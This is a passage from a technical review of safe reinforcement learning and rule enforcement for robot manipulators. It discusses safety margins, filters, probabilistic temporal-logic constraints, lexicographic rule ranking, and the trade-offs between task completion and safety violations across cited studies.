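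Such conflicts also limit the safe completion rate that any policy can reach. If the glasses block the way in 30% of test scenes, the maximum is 70%. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) warns against directly comparing safe completion rates across layouts for this reason. Rules inferred from demonstrations can also be too strict. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that one baseline, VICRL, tended to restrict its policy so much that it failed at complex manipulation.

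With the glasses 20 cm apart, a centred gripper has 4 cm to spare on each side, but a program with a 5 cm safety margin still finds no path. If the program's estimate of the gripper's position is accurate to within 2 cm, a 3 cm margin would protect the glasses and let the gripper through. If reducing the margin in steps raises completion while contacts with the glasses stay at zero, the margin was wider than needed. Checking this takes many runs, because zero contacts in 100 runs are still compatible with a contact rate of about 3%.

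With a 3 cm margin, the gripper fits but may get stuck. If the policy steers towards the left glass, a filter that only blocks unsafe movements will hold the gripper in front of that glass for the rest of the run. An engineer can run a planner from the position where the arm stopped. If the planner finds a permitted path, the problem is in the filter or in how the policy responds to it. Runs in which the arm never starts need to be counted separately, and Peng and colleagues report the share of runs that are safe only because the robot did nothing.

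Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, show a Franka arm getting stuck in this way. The arm had to pick up an open bag, and its camera-based policy spilled the contents. A filter that switched to a separate safety policy prevented the spill, but it also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. The researchers replaced the switch with the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition, which required two changes to the learned measure of safety:

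- A network trained to sort images into "safe" and "failed" gives almost every action the same score until failure is close. The researchers trained it to change its score gradually, so that the filter can compare actions earlier.
- The network that rates actions had learned only from the safety policy's cautious movements, which might never include grasping the bag. The researchers added movements from the task policy.

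The share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38% with the switching filter to 80%.

A filter can also reduce task completion by always choosing the safest action. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares this with choosing an acceptable action close to the policy's original one, on simulated tasks such as wiping and stacking blocks. Staying close to the original action gave equal or higher success in six of eight settings. But in one configuration, choosing the action took more than four times the 50 milliseconds available per step, too slow to control a physical arm in real time.

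Finally, the arm may never discover the permitted path. With a 3 cm margin, the gripper has to stay within 1 cm of the centre line. If random movement achieves this in one run out of 10,000, the arm has only about a 10% chance of reaching the bowl at least once in 1,000 training runs. To test for this problem, an engineer can start some training runs partway along a permitted path. If the arm then learns to complete the task from the normal starting position under the same rule, it had explored too little. Cautious learning can also be slow. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the proposed method kept a simulated air-hockey arm safer than the alternatives, but the arm learned more slowly.

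### When a rule raises completion

Enforcing a rule can also help a robot complete its task, as the barriers did for the hot-dog robots, partly by preventing violations that would end training runs early. This matters most in long tasks. If an untrained arm has a 5% chance of a collision at each step and every collision ends the run, only about 5% of its runs (0.95⁶⁰) last 60 steps.

A safety filter also leaves fewer actions to try. Suppose the arm has to pick the right one of 12 movements five times in a row, and at each step 4 of the 12 would hit something. If the filter removes those 4 and never removes the right movement, random choices succeed (12/8)⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as often.

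A policy that can already do the task gains little from either effect. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a simulated robot could follow its targets well without constraints, and adding them only kept its movements within the permitted limits.

Some reported gains in success depend on whether researchers count runs that break the rule as successes. If an arm completes the task in 90% of its runs but breaks the rule in half of those, its safe success rate is 45%. A filter that prevents every violation but cuts completion to 70% raises the safe success rate to 70%.

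### Requiring a probability instead of certainty

When obeying a rule every time would interfere too much with the task, an engineer can instead require the robot to satisfy it with a chosen probability. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) designed a method to meet such a requirement in every training episode, including the first. They tested it on a simulated drone moving on a grid. The constraint required the drone to collect and deliver a package within set time windows, and the drone received rewards for flying over areas worth monitoring.

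The method doesn't need exact probabilities. It needs to know which outcomes of a move are possible and which one happens with probability at least 1 − ε. A program counts the moves, d, that the robot still needs to satisfy the constraint. A failed move uses up a step and may put the robot one move farther away, so it can cost two steps. With k steps left, the robot can afford m failures, where m is (k − d)/2 rounded down. If it heads straight for its goal, its probability of success is at least

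Σ C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to m

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k moves fail.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the robot has six steps left and needs four moves. It can fail once and still reach its goal in time, so the bound is 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.89. In the worst case, its next action leaves it five moves away with five steps left, where the bound is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The robot may explore if the required probability is 0.5, but the program removes the action if it is 0.7. If the program removes every action, the robot has to head straight for its goal.

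The drone's moves actually failed 10% of the time. The table shows the results when the program's assumed failure rate was 10% and when it was 20%.

| Required probability | Satisfied, ε = 0.1 | Reward, ε = 0.1 | Satisfied, ε = 0.2 | Reward, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.1% | 205.8 | 93.6% | 141.6 |
| 0.6 | 69.0% | 195.9 | 98.1% | 144.1 |
| 0.7 | 83.9% | 193.9 | 99.0% | 130.6 |

With the correct failure rate, a stricter requirement lowered the reward only slightly. Overestimating the rate reduced the drone's reward by between a quarter and a third, because the margin was wider than necessary. A standard learner rewarded only for the delivery satisfied the constraint in 35.8% of its training episodes.

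The drone met the required probability in every test, but the proof that it always will has a gap. Suppose a robot needs eight moves and has ten steps, the required probability is 0.7, and each move has a 10% chance of failing and putting the robot one move farther away. If the robot heads straight for its goal, it succeeds with probability 0.74. If its first six moves succeed, which happens 53% of the time, the program allows a detour that leaves the robot three moves from the goal with three steps left, because its chance of success from there, 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, is still above 0.7. The chance that the robot fails once in its first six moves and still reaches the goal is 0.23. If it takes the detour whenever allowed, its overall probability of success is therefore 0.53 × 0.73 + 0.23 ≈ 0.62. The 0.74 depends on a high success rate in the runs that start well, so adding risk to those runs can bring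 the overall probability below 0.7.

Even a correct probability does not measure how severe the failures are. A requirement of 0.7 allows the robot to fail in 30% of episodes, which may be acceptable if a failure means a late parcel, but not if it means an injury.

### A full cup and a person who steps closer

Another option is to rank the rules and break the less important ones first. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives each rule a priority and looks for a plan that satisfies as many high-priority rules as possible. For a car, avoiding collisions outranks staying in the right lane. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), also about driving, measures how badly a plan breaks each rule. The violation is the negative part of the robustness:

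violation = max(0, −robustness)

A *lexicographic* planner minimises the violation of the top rule first and uses the next rule only to choose among plans that tie.

Suppose an arm is carrying a full cup to a shelf under two rules:

`G (tilt ≤ 15°) ∧ G (distance ≥ 10 cm)`

A person steps closer, and no remaining movement satisfies both. The arm has three options:

| Option | Greatest tilt | Smallest distance | Tilt violation | Distance violation |
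|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with the cup upright | 0° | 6 cm | 0° | 4 cm |
| Swing away, tilting the cup | 25° | 12 cm | 10° | 0 cm |
| Carry on, coming close to the person | 5° | 8 cm | 0° | 2 cm |

If the rule about keeping distance from the person ranks first, the arm swings away and spills the drink. If the rule about keeping the cup upright ranks first, neither stopping nor carrying on violates it. The choice then depends on the distance rule, and the arm carries on past the person.

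Neither ranking makes the arm stop, because neither rule concerns its speed. An engineer who wants it to stop near people has to add `G (distance < 10 cm → stopped)` and rank that rule first. The arm then stops if keeping the cup upright ranks second, but still swings away if distance ranks second. Stopping is also risky, because braking at 2.6 m/s² tilts the drink's surface by about 15° even in an upright cup.

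A planner could add up the violations instead of ranking the rules, but the choice of units would then determine how much each rule counts. Stopping breaks the distance rule by 4 cm, carrying on breaks it by 2 cm, and swinging away breaks the tilt rule by 10 degrees. If distance is measured in centimetres, carrying on has the lowest total, so the arm carries on. If it is measured in millimetres, the totals for stopping and carrying on rise to 40 and 20, so the arm swings away. Ranking needs no weights, but it allows no compromise, so an arm that ranks distance first would empty the whole cup to avoid coming 1 mm too close.

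Reducing the required distance to 8 cm would also resolve the conflict, since carrying on would then satisfy both rules with a robustness of zero. But if the sensors overestimate the distance by 3 cm, the arm would actually pass 5 cm from the person. Requiring a 95% probability of compliance would let the arm keep its usual plan if people step this close in only 2% of runs, but it wouldn't determine what the arm should do in those runs.

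*PoSafeNet* (2026) ranks the safety constraints on a simulated two-joint arm, putting its joint limits above keeping its end effector out of forbidden regions. In successful runs, the only ones counted, the arm never broke its joint limits. Robots can also violate soft constraints that have no explicit ranking. The robot in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* spent 11.58% of the episode above its speed limit, which the paper attributes to a conflict between the limit and completing the task.

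### Experiments that vary the strictness

An engineer choosing how strict a rule should be needs completion and violation rates at several settings, but many comparisons use only one setting. *MDPO* (2026), for example, applies the same two cost limits to all five of its simulated hand and arm tasks.

Other studies compare two or three settings. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that corrects a physical robot hand's movements to keep it from dropping objects. An adjustable weight sets the strength of the correction. Tayal and Nambi replaced their graded measure of danger with a binary signal that registers only collisions. Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt of a pretrained policy.

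| Test | What changed | Task success | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hand (Chuang and colleagues) | no filter → filter | 95.2% → 91.5% | 16 → 4 drops |
| Simulated Franka arm (Tayal and Nambi) | graded → binary signal | 45% → 25% | cost 3.50 → 1.20 |
| Simulated fetching (Tayal and Nambi) | graded → binary signal | 49% → 60% | cost 5.50 → 7.14 |
| Simulated manipulation (Huang and colleagues) | usual → short → long prompt | 43.9% → 26.4% → 6.9% | violations in 71.8% → 69.4% → 65.1% |

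In every row, better safety came with lower task success, but the size of the drop in success varied widely. If Chuang and colleagues divided their 4,800 goals equally among four conditions, the filter prevented 12 drops but led to about 44 fewer completed goals out of 1,200. The long prompt cut success by 37 percentage points and violations by less than 7. Nothing enforced the prompt, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of enforced rules.

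*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) comes closer to tracing a trade-off between safety and task success. It trains six versions of a policy with safety margins from 0 to 1 and measures both unsafe actions and ordinary manipulation. The rate of unsafe actions was lowest, at 9.67%, with a margin of 0.2, and larger margins didn't reduce it further. Safety training lowered average success on one set of tests from 73.7% to 63.5% but raised it on another from 46.9% to 49.0%. However, the margin is a term in the training objective, not a distance or time in a rule.

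Tayal and Nambi varied the threshold below which training puts safety ahead of reward, but only on a simulated car. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 increased success from 42% to 46% and reduced cost from 4.24 to 0.82. At 0.20, success was down to 37%. These figures may be unreliable because the paper's main results give 32% for the same setting, and it defines success inconsistently, once as reaching the goal safely and once as just reaching it.

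*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) varies the limits in STL rules for manipulation, including a 15° limit on tilt and a 200 N limit on force. But it applies the new limits to runs already recorded, so the robot's behaviour doesn't change. None of these studies tightens a temporal-logic rule on an arm step by step and measures completion and violations at each step. Aksaray and colleagues tightened a temporal-logic constraint this way, but for a drone on an 8-by-8 grid.
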